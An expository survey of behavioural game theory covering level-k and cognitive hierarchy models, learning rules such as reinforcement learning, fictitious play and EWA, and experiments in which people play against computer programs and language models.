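A level-2 player believes that everyone else is at level 1, which is implausible if the player has noticed that people differ. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed that players who take k steps best-respond to a mixture of everyone who takes fewer. These players know the relative numbers of those below them but ignore the possibility that anyone else takes k or more steps.

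The share of players taking k steps follows a Poisson distribution:

f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

Here τ (tau) is the average number of steps. The median estimate of τ across 24 sets of guessing-game data was 1.61. Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 as a reasonable value for other games, and the next table uses that value.

| Steps | Share of players | Guess under level-k | Guess under cognitive hierarchy |
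|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

A two-step player thinks that 40% of the others take no steps and 60% take one, expects an average of 40, and guesses 26.7. As the number of steps grows, the guess levels off just above 22, which is two-thirds of the whole group's predicted average of 33.5. Thinking further therefore makes players' beliefs more accurate in this model, but less accurate in level-k, where their guesses end up near 0.

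Nagel's first round favours level-k on one point, since few players guessed between 26 and 29, where the cognitive hierarchy model puts its two-step players. Camerer and colleagues acknowledge that level-k fits about as well overall. Part of their case for assuming that players expect a mixture of lower-level opponents comes from games in which players choose whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. If there is room for more than half, a level-1 player expects half of the others to enter and so enters. A level-2 player expects all the others to enter and stays out, and each further level reverses the decision again. Actual entry instead rises smoothly with the room available.

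### Sixteen guesses per person

One guess is weak evidence of how a person thinks. In Nagel's game, a level 2 player would guess 22, but so would someone who ruled out every number above 66.7 and assumed that the others pick at random from the rest.

Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, separated such rules by having 88 students play 16 different games. In each game, two players each tried to guess their own target times their partner's guess, within limits that could differ between them. Players met a new partner for every game and got no feedback. For example, a player might have a target of 0.7 and limits of 300 and 500, while the partner has limits of 100 and 900.

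| Partner's target | Level 1 guesses | Level 2 guesses | Equilibrium guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 350 | 364 | 300 |
| 1.5 | 350 | 420 | 500 |

The level-1 guess is 0.7 times the midpoint of the partner's limits, so it does not depend on the partner's target. The player's equilibrium guess jumps from their lower limit to their upper limit because the product of the two targets rises from just below 1 to just above 1.

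Of the 88 students, 43 each matched one rule's guess to within half a point in at least seven of the games, although each game allowed 200 to 800 whole-number guesses. Of these 43, 20 followed level 1, 12 level 2, 3 level 3 and 8 equilibrium. Matches this precise are hard to explain by chance, risk aversion or confusion.

The computer also hid the targets and limits from 71 of the students until they looked them up, giving the researchers a second record of their reasoning. A level-1 player needs only their own target and the partner's limits, while a level-2 player also needs the partner's target and their own limits. Using both guesses and lookups, Costa-Gomes and Crawford could reliably classify 55 students: 29 at level 1, 14 at level 2, one at level 3, ten at equilibrium and one who responded to what people actually did. The lookups changed few classifications, so most of the evidence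 comes from the guesses. The other 33 students may have followed unidentified rules, or no rule at all.

### What do level-0 players do?

All of these predictions depend on what level-0 players do, which researchers usually assume. In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) instead looked for it in the explanations of 72 people at the University of Virginia, who played in teams of two. Each person suggested a choice and wrote a message to persuade their teammate. Assistants then used the messages to judge where each person's reasoning started and how many steps it took.

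In the guessing game, suggestions averaged 36.6, almost exactly Nagel's figure. Eleven people showed no strategic reasoning, and their suggestions averaged 50. The messages of 35 people revealed what they expected from non-strategic players, and these expectations averaged 58. The difference between 50 and 58 was not statistically significant, but with only eleven people in one group, a test would detect only a large difference.

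The usual assumption fit people's choices less well in a version of the 11–20 game. In the original game, two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the partner. Level 0 presumably asks for 20, so levels 1, 2 and 3 ask for 19, 18 and 17. Goeree, Louis and Zhang put the amounts in a row of boxes, from 19 on the left down to 11, with 20 at the far right, and gave the bonus to the player whose box was immediately to the left of the partner's. Level 1 should therefore choose 11, and level 9 should choose 19. Yet 47 of the 72 people suggested 19 or 20.

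Wang and colleagues trace part of this to level 0. Of the 31 people whose messages showed no strategic reasoning, only 12 suggested 20 and eight suggested 19. The best choice against this group is 19, which makes 19 level 1. But other players' messages show that they expected 20 with 70% probability, and at those odds choosing 11 earns 25 points on average, compared with about 21 for 19 and a sure 20 for 20. A better explanation may be that people wanted a safe payoff, which 34 of the 47 mentioned and the level-k model leaves out.

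### Does a person have a level?

Of the same 72 people, 11 were clear level-0 players in the guessing game and 31 were in the rearranged 11–20 game. The correlation between people's choices in the two games was −0.02. The correlation between the levels that assistants read from their messages was about 0.26, which suggests that some of the instability comes from inferring levels from choices. But that correlation is still weak, and neither version of the estimate was statistically significant at the 5% level. Someone's level in one game is therefore a weak predictor of their level in another.

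A person's level depends on what they expect of others. A player who can calculate ten steps should still guess about 24 if the rest of the group averages 36. Costa-Gomes and Crawford taught students one of several rules for guessing, which included equilibrium and level-k rules, and had them play a computer that followed a known rule. Most could then identify the guesses of any of the rules, including equilibrium. This suggests that untrained players missed equilibrium mainly because of their beliefs. But about a fifth of the students dropped out or failed a test of understanding, and equilibrium was harder to learn than the level-k rules. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which people's levels were more stable against robots whose level they knew.

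Ability matters somewhat. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, gave 394 Purdue students an abstract reasoning test before they played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Among those the researchers could classify as level 1 or level 2, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a chance of being at level 2 that was 9 percentage points higher.

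### Levels in 25 prisoner's dilemmas

In a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, every player above level 0 defects, so their choices don't show how many steps ahead they reason. Gill and Rosokha therefore applied the levels to strategies for a whole match. They used the payoffs in the earlier table, with R at 32, 40 or 48, and a 75% chance of another round. Before each match, students chose one of ten strategies, such as always defect or tit-for-tat, and the computer played it for them against a new partner. In matches 1 and 25, students were also paid to forecast how often others chose each strategy.

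The forecasts matter because different levels can choose the same strategy. When R is 32, always defecting is the best response both for a level-1 player who thinks all ten strategies are equally likely and for a level-2 player who expects everyone to defect. Gill and Rosokha required both the forecast and the choice to fit a level, with some room for error.

| Fits | Match 1 | Match 25 |
|---|---|---|
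| Level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Both | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Neither | 30.7% | 34.1% |

Gill and Rosokha conclude that people shift to higher levels with experience, and they cite several experiments with single-round choices that found the same. However, students could have reached level 2 by watching their opponents, without any extra reasoning. After 24 matches against people who mostly defect, a student will expect defection, which is also what a level-2 player expects when R is 32. Gill and Rosokha's earlier analysis of the same data found that students became more optimistic after meeting a cooperative opponent, so experience did change beliefs directly. The experiment measured beliefs only in the first and last matches, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

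### First encounters and the hundredth round

These models are most useful before players have experience of a game. In the raised matching pennies game, the cognitive hierarchy model predicts 89% Top and 28% Left, using an average of 1.5 steps taken from other games and without being fitted to this one. Row players who take at least one step choose Top, because they expect Column to choose Left more than one time in eight. Column players who take one step expect Row to choose evenly between Top and Bottom, so they are indifferent, and those who take more steps choose Right. Goeree and Holt's students chose Top 96% of the time and Left 16% of the time. The model comes much closer to their behaviour than Nash equilibrium does for Top, but not for Left.

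But the model has no rule for changing beliefs, so it predicts the same 89% and 28% in every round. A Column player who had watched Row choose Top nine times out of ten would have good reason to stop choosing Left. *A cognitive hierarchy theory of one-shot games*, an earlier paper on the model, therefore applies it only to games played once and to the starting point of repeated games.

In the guessing game, the model predicts an average of about 33 in every round, but Camerer and colleagues note that the average moves close to 0 when the same group keeps playing. Nagel fixed this by starting the steps from the previous round's average, but the prediction then depends mostly on what happened in that round. From a first average of 36.7, a group that always takes one step would average below 1 by round ten, and a group that always takes two steps would do so by round six. By the hundredth round,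 both averages would be so close to 0 that researchers could no longer tell from the guesses how many steps each group takes.

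## Which learning rules describe how people adjust?

Level-k models describe people's first choices, so predicting later rounds also requires a rule for how people change their choices in response to results. Most of the rules researchers have tested belong to two families. Under reinforcement learning, a player repeats actions that have earned high payoffs. Under belief learning, which includes fictitious play, a player forecasts the opponent's choice from past rounds and responds to that forecast. Reinforcement learning requires only a player's own payoffs, while belief learning requires seeing what the opponent did and knowing what each action would have earned against it.

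### Repeating what paid off

Edward Thorndike proposed in 1898 that actions become more likely when good results follow them. *Predicting How People Play Games* (Erev and Roth, 1998) turned this idea into a rule for games. Each action has a number called its propensity, and a player chooses each action with probability proportional to that number. All propensities start equal. After each round, the propensity of the action just played rises by the payoff it earned minus the lowest payoff in the game.

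Suppose Row starts the raised matching pennies game with both propensities at 100. If she plays Top against Left, she earns 320 cents, which is 280 above the minimum. Top's propensity rises to 380, and she will choose Top with 79% probability in the next round. If she instead plays Bottom against Right, she earns 80 cents, Bottom's propensity rises to 140, and she will choose Bottom with 58% probability. The rule produces an own-payoff effect because a win at Top raises the probability of repeating that choice much more than a win at Bottom does.

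Erev and Roth tested the rule on 12 games, taken from every experiment they could find with at least 100 rounds of a game whose only equilibrium is mixed, plus a new experiment of their own. They reported that even a version with one adjustable parameter, the size of the starting propensities, robustly outperformed equilibrium. Sarin and Vahid (1999), in a paper also titled *Predicting How People Play Games*, reprint the scores for each game. The next table converts these scores into a typical prediction error in percentage points, the square root of the average squared gap between the predicted and actual shares of choices. It lists five games that follow a design from a 1960 book by Patrick Suppes and Richard Atkinson separately from the other seven.

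| Model | All 12 games | Suppes–Atkinson design | Other seven games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 19 | 26 | 11 |
| Reinforcement, one parameter | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| Reinforcement, three parameters | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Fictitious play with errors, four parameters | 8 | 5 | 10 |

The one-parameter rule's advantage over equilibrium comes entirely from the Suppes–Atkinson games. Four of those five experiments paid no money, and in at least two the players did not know the payoffs, so they could not have worked out the equilibrium. In the other seven games, equilibrium did slightly better than the one-parameter rule. In O'Neill's card game it did far better, typically missing by 4 points while the rule missed by 13. The three-parameter version, in which players also forget and experiment, beats equilibrium in both groups of games, but by only about two points in the group of seven.

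### A rule that contains both families

Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, combined the two families in one rule, usually shortened to EWA. A player keeps two kinds of number: an attraction A for each action, and an experience weight N, which measures how much past experience counts against the latest round. After each round, both change:

N(new) = φ × (1 − κ) × N(old) + 1

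A(new) = [φ × N(old) × A(old) + w × payoff] / N(new)

For the action the player chose, the payoff is what that action earned, and w is 1. For every other action, the payoff is what that action would have earned against the opponent's actual choice, and w is δ. The player then chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(λ × A), the same logit rule as in QRE.

The four parameters have separate jobs:

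- **φ (phi)** is how much of the past survives each round. At 1 the player forgets nothing, and at 0 only the last round counts.
- **δ (delta)** is the weight on payoffs the player missed, compared with payoffs the player received.
- **κ (kappa)** determines whether attractions are averages of past payoffs (0) or running totals (1).
- **λ (lambda)** is the precision, which says how sharply choices follow attractions.

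Suppose φ is 0.9, κ is 0, δ is 0.5 and λ is 1, N starts at 1, and all attractions start at 0. A player chooses X and earns 1, while Y would have paid 2. N becomes 0.9 × 1 + 1 = 1.9. X's attraction becomes 1/1.9 and Y's becomes 0.5 × 2/1.9, both about 0.53. The player is now equally likely to choose either, because a missed payoff of 2 counts as much as a received payoff of 1. If δ were 0, Y's attraction would stay at 0 and the player would choose X 63% of the time. If δ were 1, Y's attraction would rise to 1.05 and the player would choose Y 63% of the time.

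The effect of κ builds up over many rounds. If a player chooses an action every round and it always pays 1, its attraction approaches 1 when κ is 0 and 10 when κ is 1. A player with a λ of 1 would then choose that action over an alternative with an attraction of 0 about 73% of the time when κ is 0 and more than 99.9% of the time when κ is 1. Players whose attractions are running totals can therefore end up choosing one action almost every time, while players who average keep making mistakes.

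Particular settings turn EWA into the older rules:

| Rule | δ | κ | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement, with running totals | 0 | 1 | any |
| Reinforcement, with averages | 0 | 0 | any |
| Weighted fictitious play | 1 | 0 | between 0 and 1 |
| Fictitious play | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Response to the opponent's last choice | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Fictitious play is a special case of EWA, even though it relies on forecasts and EWA doesn't. Suppose Row in the raised game has seen Column play Right, Right and Left. Under fictitious play, Row gives Left a probability of one third, so Top is worth 320/3 + 2 × 40/3, or 133 cents. EWA averages what Top would have paid in the three rounds, 40, 40 and 320 cents, and also gets 133. The two calculations always agree if the player counts missed payoffs in full. Reinforcement and belief learning therefore differ in how much weight people give to the payoffs of actions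 they didn't take.

Camerer and Ho estimated the parameters on part of three sets of experimental data and then predicted the rest. Their estimates of δ were around 0.5 and those of φ were between about 0.8 and 1, while those of κ covered its whole range from 0 to 1. Reinforcement and belief learning generally fitted worse than EWA, though belief learning did better in some constant-sum games. The working-paper version (1997) reports that reinforcement often fitted the estimation data better than belief learning but predicted the held-back data worse.

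Other experiments also suggest that δ is above 0, since showing people what their other actions would have earned changes what they do, as it did when Friedman and colleagues had people play the game of chicken.

### Predicting games nobody had played

A rule with five parameters can fit old data more easily than a rule with two, so predicting new games is a fairer test. Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007), in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*, ran such a test with 40 randomly drawn constant-sum games, in which fixed pairs played 500 rounds. They estimated each model's parameters on 30 games and used them to predict the other ten, in which a chi-square test had rejected minimax for every pair.

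They also devised a measure of how useful a prediction is when every model is known to be somewhat wrong. A new pair's behaviour can be predicted from a model or from the average of other pairs who played the same game. If behaviour varies between pairs with variance S², the average of m pairs predicts a new pair with an expected squared error of S² + S²/m. Setting this equal to the model's squared error, M, and solving for m gives:

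m = S² / (M − S²)

This measure is called the equivalent number of observations. A model that scores 10 predicts how a new pair will play as accurately as data from ten other pairs would.

| Model | Parameters | Error, 30 games used for fitting | Error, ten new games | Equivalent pairs, rounds 1–100 | Equivalent pairs, rounds 401–500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0.0389 | 0.0572 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
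| Reinforcement | 2 | 0.0223 | 0.0274 | 37.4 | 12.7 |
| Fictitious play with errors | 2 | 0.0239 | 0.0287 | 9.8 | 16.3 |
| EWA | 5 | 0.0211 | 0.0284 | 7.0 | 15.4 |
| Impulse balance | 1 | 0.0333 | 0.0293 | 4.7 | 31.1 |

In the first hundred rounds, equilibrium predicted how a new pair would play less accurately than watching one other pair did. Even after 400 rounds of practice, it was less accurate than watching two other pairs. EWA fitted the 30 games most closely but predicted the ten new ones slightly less well than plain reinforcement, which suggests that some of its extra parameters were fitting noise.

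The learning rules differ little in accuracy. Variance between pairs sets a minimum error of 0.0255 over all 500 rounds, and the three learning rules in the table came within 0.0033 of it. Near that minimum, a tiny change in error greatly changes the equivalent number of pairs. In the last hundred rounds, a variant of fictitious play had an equivalent number of 107 with an error of 0.0387, while EWA had 15 with an error of 0.0408. The evidence that learning rules predict play in these games better than equilibrium does is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any one rule over the others.

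### Letting the parameters adjust themselves

Critics complained that EWA had too many free parameters. In *Self-tuning experience weighted attraction learning in games*, Ho, Camerer and Chong (2007) responded by fixing some of them and replacing two others with functions of what the player has seen, which leaves only λ to estimate. Ioannou and Romero (2014) describe both functions in detail in *Learning With Repeated-Game Strategies*.

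The function for δ gives full weight to a missed payoff if it was at least as high as the one the player received, and no weight otherwise. As play approaches equilibrium, players miss better payoffs less often, so a player who at first behaves like a belief learner gradually comes to behave like a reinforcement learner.

The function for φ measures surprise by comparing the opponent's latest choice with the opponent's average behaviour so far. It adds up the squared differences and subtracts half the sum from 1. If an opponent plays Left nine times and then Right, the average is 90% Left, the squared differences are 0.81 and 0.81, and φ falls to 0.19, so the player mostly discards the old experience. If the opponent has instead played each side five times, ending with Right, φ is 0.75.

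Ho, Camerer and Chong tested the model on seven games. It predicted behaviour in new games as well as the original EWA did, and fitted reliably better than QRE. The comparison with QRE is weak evidence about how people learn, because QRE predicts the same behaviour in every round and people in these experiments changed theirs.

### Can the data tell the rules apart?

If several rules predict about equally well, the parameter estimates may not reveal how people learn. In 2001, Timothy Salmon simulated players who followed known rules and checked whether the usual statistical methods could recover them. Shachat and Swarthout (2002), in *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence*, report that he found very high rates of both rejecting the true rule and failing to reject a false one. Researchers see only the players' choices, not their attractions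 or choice probabilities. The players also respond to each other, so both learn from the same history.

The random games show how imprecise the estimates can be. With all EWA parameters free, Erev and colleagues' best fit had a δ of 0.3 and a φ of 0.2, meaning that people learn mostly from the payoffs they actually received and forget almost everything within a few rounds. Fixing φ at 1, so that players forget nothing, raised δ to 0.9. These are very different accounts of human learning, yet the error on the ten new games rose only from 0.0284 to 0.0301.

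It can be hard to tell even whether people choose at random or always pick the action they estimate to be best. Sarin and Vahid proposed a rule in which a player keeps one estimate of each action's payoff, always picks the action with the highest estimate, and then moves that estimate a little towards the payoff it earned. Under Erev and Roth's rule, players choose by chance. When each of the 12 games was predicted from parameters estimated on the other 11, the two rules had almost identical average squared errors, at 0.0101 and 0.0102.

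Differences between people can also make one learning rule look like another, as Nathaniel Wilcox showed in 2006. Suppose two players of ordinary matching pennies learn nothing, and one shows heads 80% of the time while the other shows tails 80% of the time. Together they show heads half the time, but each repeats the previous choice in 68% of rounds. A researcher who fits one set of parameters to both will conclude that choosing an action makes people more likely to choose it again, as reinforcement predicts. Fitting everyone together therefore biases estimates against belief learning and pushes δ down. Wilcox found that letting the parameters vary from person to person greatly reduced the bias, even when he assumed the wrong pattern of variation. Much of the early work fitted everyone together, so the δ of about 0.5 may be too low.

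Rules that match average behavior can still miss how individuals behave. Shachat and Swarthout (2008) fitted Erev and Roth's rule and EWA to fixed pairs in two games with mixed equilibria, then simulated the rules playing themselves. The simulated pairs matched the average choice frequencies but varied much less from one another than the human pairs. The fitted rules also gave so much weight to the distant past that choice probabilities barely moved from round to round, whereas the beliefs students reported to Nyarko and Schotter swung widely. Nyarko and Schotter found that a model using those beliefs outperformed both rules.

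There are two good replies to these criticisms. First, someone who wants only to predict how often people will choose each action doesn't need to know which rule is true, and several rules predicted this well enough in the ten new games. Second, experimenters can choose games in which the rules make clearly different predictions. Erev and colleagues note that the differences become much more apparent when players get limited feedback or when rare outcomes have a large effect on earnings.

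In the guessing game, only the winner earns anything, so in a group of 16, a reinforcement learner who loses learns nothing from the round. Yet guesses in Nagel's groups fell sharply within four rounds. People must have been responding to what other guesses would have earned, or to the announced average.

### Learning what to do in a whole match

The rules so far assume that a player learns about single actions and takes the opponent's behaviour as given. In each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, defecting pays more whatever the partner does. A belief learner therefore rates defecting above cooperating after every round and learns to defect, but many pairs of people learn to cooperate. A belief learner also has no reason to teach a partner.

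Camerer and Ho acknowledged the problem, writing that actions "are not always the most natural candidates" for what players learn about. One remedy is to let players learn which strategy to use over a series of rounds. Ioannou and Romero gave the self-tuning rule a set of simple strategies, including grim trigger and always defecting. Players updated their attractions after blocks of several rounds instead of after each round.

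Players cannot see what an unused strategy would have earned, because the partner would have responded to it differently. A player who has always defected, for example, cannot tell from past rounds what tit-for-tat would have earned. In Ioannou and Romero's version, players therefore work out which strategies are consistent with the partner's recent choices, give more weight to those that fit a longer run of choices, and calculate what each of their own strategies would have earned against them.

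In their simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger was the most common strategy. Pairs that settled quickly ended up cooperating, while those that took very long ended up defecting. In battle of the sexes, pairs most often alternated between the two equilibria. They also report that learning rules applied to strategies matched the behaviour of people playing four such games substantially better than the same rules applied to single actions.

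A second remedy is to add sophisticated players, who know that others are learning. Chong, Camerer and Ho (2006), in *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information*, added such players to a model of trust and market-entry games in which one player stays for many rounds while the opponents change. Using data from 28 sessions, they estimated that most of the long-staying players were sophisticated and that the short-staying ones became more sophisticated with experience. The model outperformed standard equilibrium models by a wide margin, but Ioannou and Romero point out that it applies only to games with that structure.

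In 2024, Drew Fudenberg and Gustav Karreskog Rehbinder published a simpler model of how people play the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. In their model, experience and the payoffs affect only whether a player cooperates in the first round of a match. Each later choice depends only on what happened in the previous round. On data they had not used for fitting, simulations of this model predicted cooperation rates at least as well as models with more parameters and machine-learning methods that are harder to interpret. The simulations could also predict how cooperation would change if sessions were longer.

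The earlier match totals for R at 40 and a 75% chance of another round help explain why learning about the opening move works. Against a partner who plays grim trigger, always defecting earns 10 points more in the first round than also playing grim trigger, but 35 fewer over the whole match. A player whose opening choice is reinforced by the match total will therefore learn to cooperate if enough partners cooperate. The assumption about later rounds also agrees with Backhaus and Breitmoser's data, in which cooperation depended heavily on the previous round's outcome.

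Learning rules that respond to the previous round do not necessarily behave like people, though. With standard settings, Kasberger and colleagues' Q-learning programs, which are reinforcement learners of this kind, cooperated less than people. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's model has an advantage because it takes the responses within a match from human data and learns only the first move.

### Where the rules lead

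Even when play under these rules converges, it rarely converges to Nash equilibrium. If attractions are averages and λ stays fixed, a belief learner keeps making mistakes, so play can converge only to a point where each player's choices are a logit response to the other's, which is a quantal response equilibrium (QRE). If players forget earlier rounds, their play will keep fluctuating around that point.

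Theorists have proved that fictitious play without errors or forgetting converges, at least in frequencies, in two-person zero-sum games, in two-by-two games, and in games that players can solve by repeatedly eliminating inferior actions. In some games with three or more actions, such as the unstable version of rock-paper-scissors, belief learners cycle instead. In coordination games, learners can settle on any of the pure equilibria, depending on the first few rounds. The median-effort groups that stayed at their first median fit this pattern.

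How long convergence takes can matter more than whether it happens. *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (Roth and Erev, 1995) applied a reinforcement learning rule to three games in which the equilibrium gives nearly everything to one side. People approached the equilibrium in two of the games but not in the third, the ultimatum game, and the rule matched this pattern. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In equilibrium, the responder accepts any positive amount, so the proposer offers almost nothing.

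Reinforcement explains why people don't reach the equilibrium in the ultimatum game. A responder who rejects $1 out of $10 gives up only $1, so responders learn slowly to accept low offers. The proposer loses $9 from the same rejection and quickly learns to offer more. Low offers therefore become rare before responders have had much chance to learn to accept them. Play might still move towards the equilibrium over a very large number of rounds, but a laboratory session ends long before that.

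## How do people play against computer programs that follow a rule or learn?

Researchers struggle to tell learning rules apart when two people learn from each other. If a program replaces one player, the experimenter knows exactly how that side behaves. Using a program also allows a fairer test of mixed equilibrium. When a human opponent strays from the equilibrium mix, a Row player is right to abandon her own, so her choices are weak evidence of whether she could play it.

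### What changes when a program replaces a person

Experimenters have used programmed players for more than fifty years. March (2019) reviewed 90 of these experiments in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper later published in a journal as *Strategic interactions between humans and artificial intelligence* (2021). People often acted more selfishly and more rationally against programs than against human opponents, and they often learned to exploit the program, even one that reacted to their choices. There were exceptions, such as trading programs that earned more than people in experimental markets.

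The evidence on selfishness comes mostly from public goods experiments, in which each member of a group can keep some money or contribute it to a fund that benefits everyone. Each member always earns more by keeping it all. People contribute about half as much when the rest of the group consists of programs that replay earlier players' contributions as they do in ordinary groups. Nobody else gains from what people contribute alongside programs, so kindness towards the group can't explain it. March takes this as a sign that confusion accounts for about half of what people contribute in ordinary groups.

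In one asset-market experiment, a single person traded with programs, knowing that they followed the equilibrium strategy. Prices strayed from the asset's true value half as much as when people traded with each other. The reason may be that the person no longer had to worry about what other traders would do, rather than that they were more rational.

In repeated prisoner's dilemmas, people cooperate more with a program that plays tit-for-tat than with each other or with a program that cooperates at a fixed rate. Andreoni and Miller gave players a known chance of meeting a tit-for-tat program, and players cooperated more when that chance was higher, as the 1982 theory of rational cooperation predicts.

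March also points out that few of the 90 experiments were designed to compare human and programmed opponents. Most used programs to simplify the design, which can remove behaviour that matters. For example, human buyers sometimes refuse a high price even when they would gain from buying, and this restrains sellers. Programmed buyers usually accept any price below the value assigned to the good.

### An opponent that plays the equilibrium mix

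Departing from equilibrium doesn't change a player's expected payoff against an opponent who draws from the equilibrium mix. Shachat and Swarthout (2008), in *How do people play against Nash opponents in games*, tested whether people settle on their own equilibrium mix anyway. Sixty students played one of two games for 200 rounds, the first 23 against each other. Then, without telling them, the experimenters replaced each student's partner with a program that drew from the equilibrium probabilities. The program showed its choice only after both students had made theirs, so the pace of play didn't reveal the switch.

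In the game Pursue-Evade, Row takes one point from Column if both choose Left, two points if both choose Right, and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, each player chooses Left two-thirds of the time. In Gamble-Safe, each player has a safe action that always pays one point and a gamble that pays two points or nothing. In equilibrium, each player gambles half the time, though gambling earns no more on average than playing safe. The table covers the last 100 rounds.

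| Game and role | Equilibrium share of Left (the gamble in Gamble-Safe) | Students who missed it (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue-Evade, Row | 67% | 6 |
| Pursue-Evade, Column | 67% | 14 |
| Gamble-Safe, Row | 50% | 11 |
| Gamble-Safe, Column | 50% | 10 |

Only half of the students in Pursue-Evade chose Left at a rate consistent with 50%, and 16 of the 30 in Gamble-Safe clearly leaned towards the safe action. Chance alone would produce about one such deviation in each group. The runs test rejected independence for 26 of the 60 students, 22 of whom repeated their choices more often than independent play would produce. This fits the suggestion that playing through a computer encourages repetition.

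The secrecy doesn't explain the result. Lieberman, Messick and Fox each ran similar experiments in the 1960s and 1970s and told people that they were playing a computer, though not which strategy it used. Their players also missed the equilibrium mix, and only Fox's drifted weakly towards it.

*Man versus Nash* (Shachat, Swarthout and Wei, 2011) revised the 2008 study using a hidden Markov model. The model treats each player as being in one of several unseen states, such as always choosing Left or mixing evenly, and estimates how players move between them. Shachat and colleagues concluded that a mixed equilibrium is not self-enforcing unless it is an even split. Players often stuck to one action for a while, then switched to the other. The exception for even splits is probably a coincidence, since people also lean towards 50-50 in games whose equilibrium is not 50-50.

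### Biased mixtures and hidden patterns

People do respond when they can gain from the program's mix. In one of Lieberman's treatments, the opponent played the equilibrium mix for 100 rounds and then switched to 50-50 without warning. Players chose the best response about 20% of the time just after the switch and about 70% by the end. Fox's program chose one action 60% of the time for 200 rounds, and the share of best responses among his players rose from just over half to about 75%. In ordinary matching pennies, someone who picks the right side 75% of the time against a 60-40 opponent wins 55% of rounds. Always picking that side would win 60%, so this player gets half of the possible gain over the 50% that random play wins. In *Do We Detect and Exploit Mixed Strategy Play by Opponents?* (2004), Shachat and Swarthout reported that their subjects also exploited fixed mixes, though some did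 much better than others.

Players can spot an opponent who favours one action by counting its moves, but patterns in the order of moves are harder to find. In an experiment that Brockbank and Vul published in 2024, 411 people played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of 15 programs. Some programs followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever would beat the person's previous move. Others looked for patterns in the person's moves and played to beat the next one. The players knew that each program's strategy was fixed but not what it was, and anyone who worked it out could exploit it.

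Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, reanalysed these games and had four language models play against the same programs. People did much better than chance against the simpler fixed rules, but no better than chance against the three most complex ones. They also generally won less against programs that adapted to them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1, all released in 2025, won more often than people and found the patterns sooner. People's win rates eventually reached a similar level, so part of their disadvantage was that they learned more slowly.

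To find out what people were tracking, Wang and colleagues had a language model write and refine short programs to predict the players' choices. The simplest program that predicted people well counted how often the opponent had played each move and estimated the payoff of each of the player's own moves after each combination of moves in the previous round. The programs that best predicted Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 also kept separate counts of the opponent's moves depending on what had come before.

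A player who only counts moves can't detect an opponent who cycles through Rock, Paper and Scissors in order, because each move comes up a third of the time. A player with only the other record can learn to beat this opponent, but slowly. There are nine combinations of previous moves and three possible replies to each, so a 300-round game, spread evenly, would give about 11 rounds for each of the 27 estimates. This is only a plausible account of why people are slow, since a program can predict choices well without working the way players' minds do. It also describes the average player, and experts may track more.

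### Programs that learn

Learning programs are sometimes easier to beat than fixed ones. Suppose a program follows fictitious play in matching pennies and wins when the coins match. It shows whichever side the person has shown more often, so the person can win by showing the other. Once this evens the tally, the program's rule favours neither side and the person wins half the time. That round makes the tally uneven again, so the person is certain to win the next one. Someone who keeps the same tally as the program therefore wins 75% of the rounds.

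People learned to exploit fictitious play without knowing the program's rule. Shachat and Swarthout report that Messick's players earned substantially more than the equilibrium payoff against fictitious play, and more still against a version that remembered only the last five rounds. In O'Neill's card game, Giorgio Coricelli's players beat fictitious play significantly more often than people beat each other.

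A person can also lead a learning program, much as a teacher in a fixed pair tries to change what a partner expects. *Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008) reports a large internet experiment on this. The programs followed one of five rules: best response, fictitious play, imitation, reinforcement, or trial and error. Players didn't know which rule they faced. They often tried to lead the program, and they could exploit every rule except imitation.

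A two-firm example shows why imitation might be different. Suppose the price is 120 minus the firms' total output, and production costs nothing. In equilibrium each firm produces 40 and earns 1,600. If a person produces 60 instead, a program that best-responds to the last round will cut its output to 30. The person earns 1,200 in the first round, before the program reacts, and 1,800 in every later round.

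Now suppose the program copies whichever firm earned more in the last round. In the first round the person earns 1,200 and the program 800, so the program moves to 60 too. The price falls to zero and neither earns anything. If the person cuts output to 30, the program earns more and stays at 60, which leaves the person with 900 a round. At any positive price the firm with the larger output earns more, so whenever the person produces more than the program, the program raises its output to match.

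Rules with some randomness are harder to exploit. In their 2002 experiment, Shachat and Swarthout ran the same two games with the same secret switch after 23 rounds, but the programs used Erev and Roth's reinforcement rule or experience-weighted attraction, with parameters fitted to earlier human play. In most comparisons, the programs' share of Left changed steadily with the human opponent's share, in the direction of the best response. There was no such relationship when two people played each other, so the programs were better than people at detecting exploitable play.

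The programs still earned no more than people in the same role did against human opponents. Of six comparisons, four showed no significant difference and two favoured the person. The programs' adjustments were small, partly because both learning rules sometimes choose the worse action. Even when one student played safe in every round, the program chose the best response only about 70% of the time. Payoffs in both games also change little near the equilibrium, and the programs reacted to differences that were just noise. The programs were built to resemble the average person, so these results are weak evidence about what a learning program designed to win could do.

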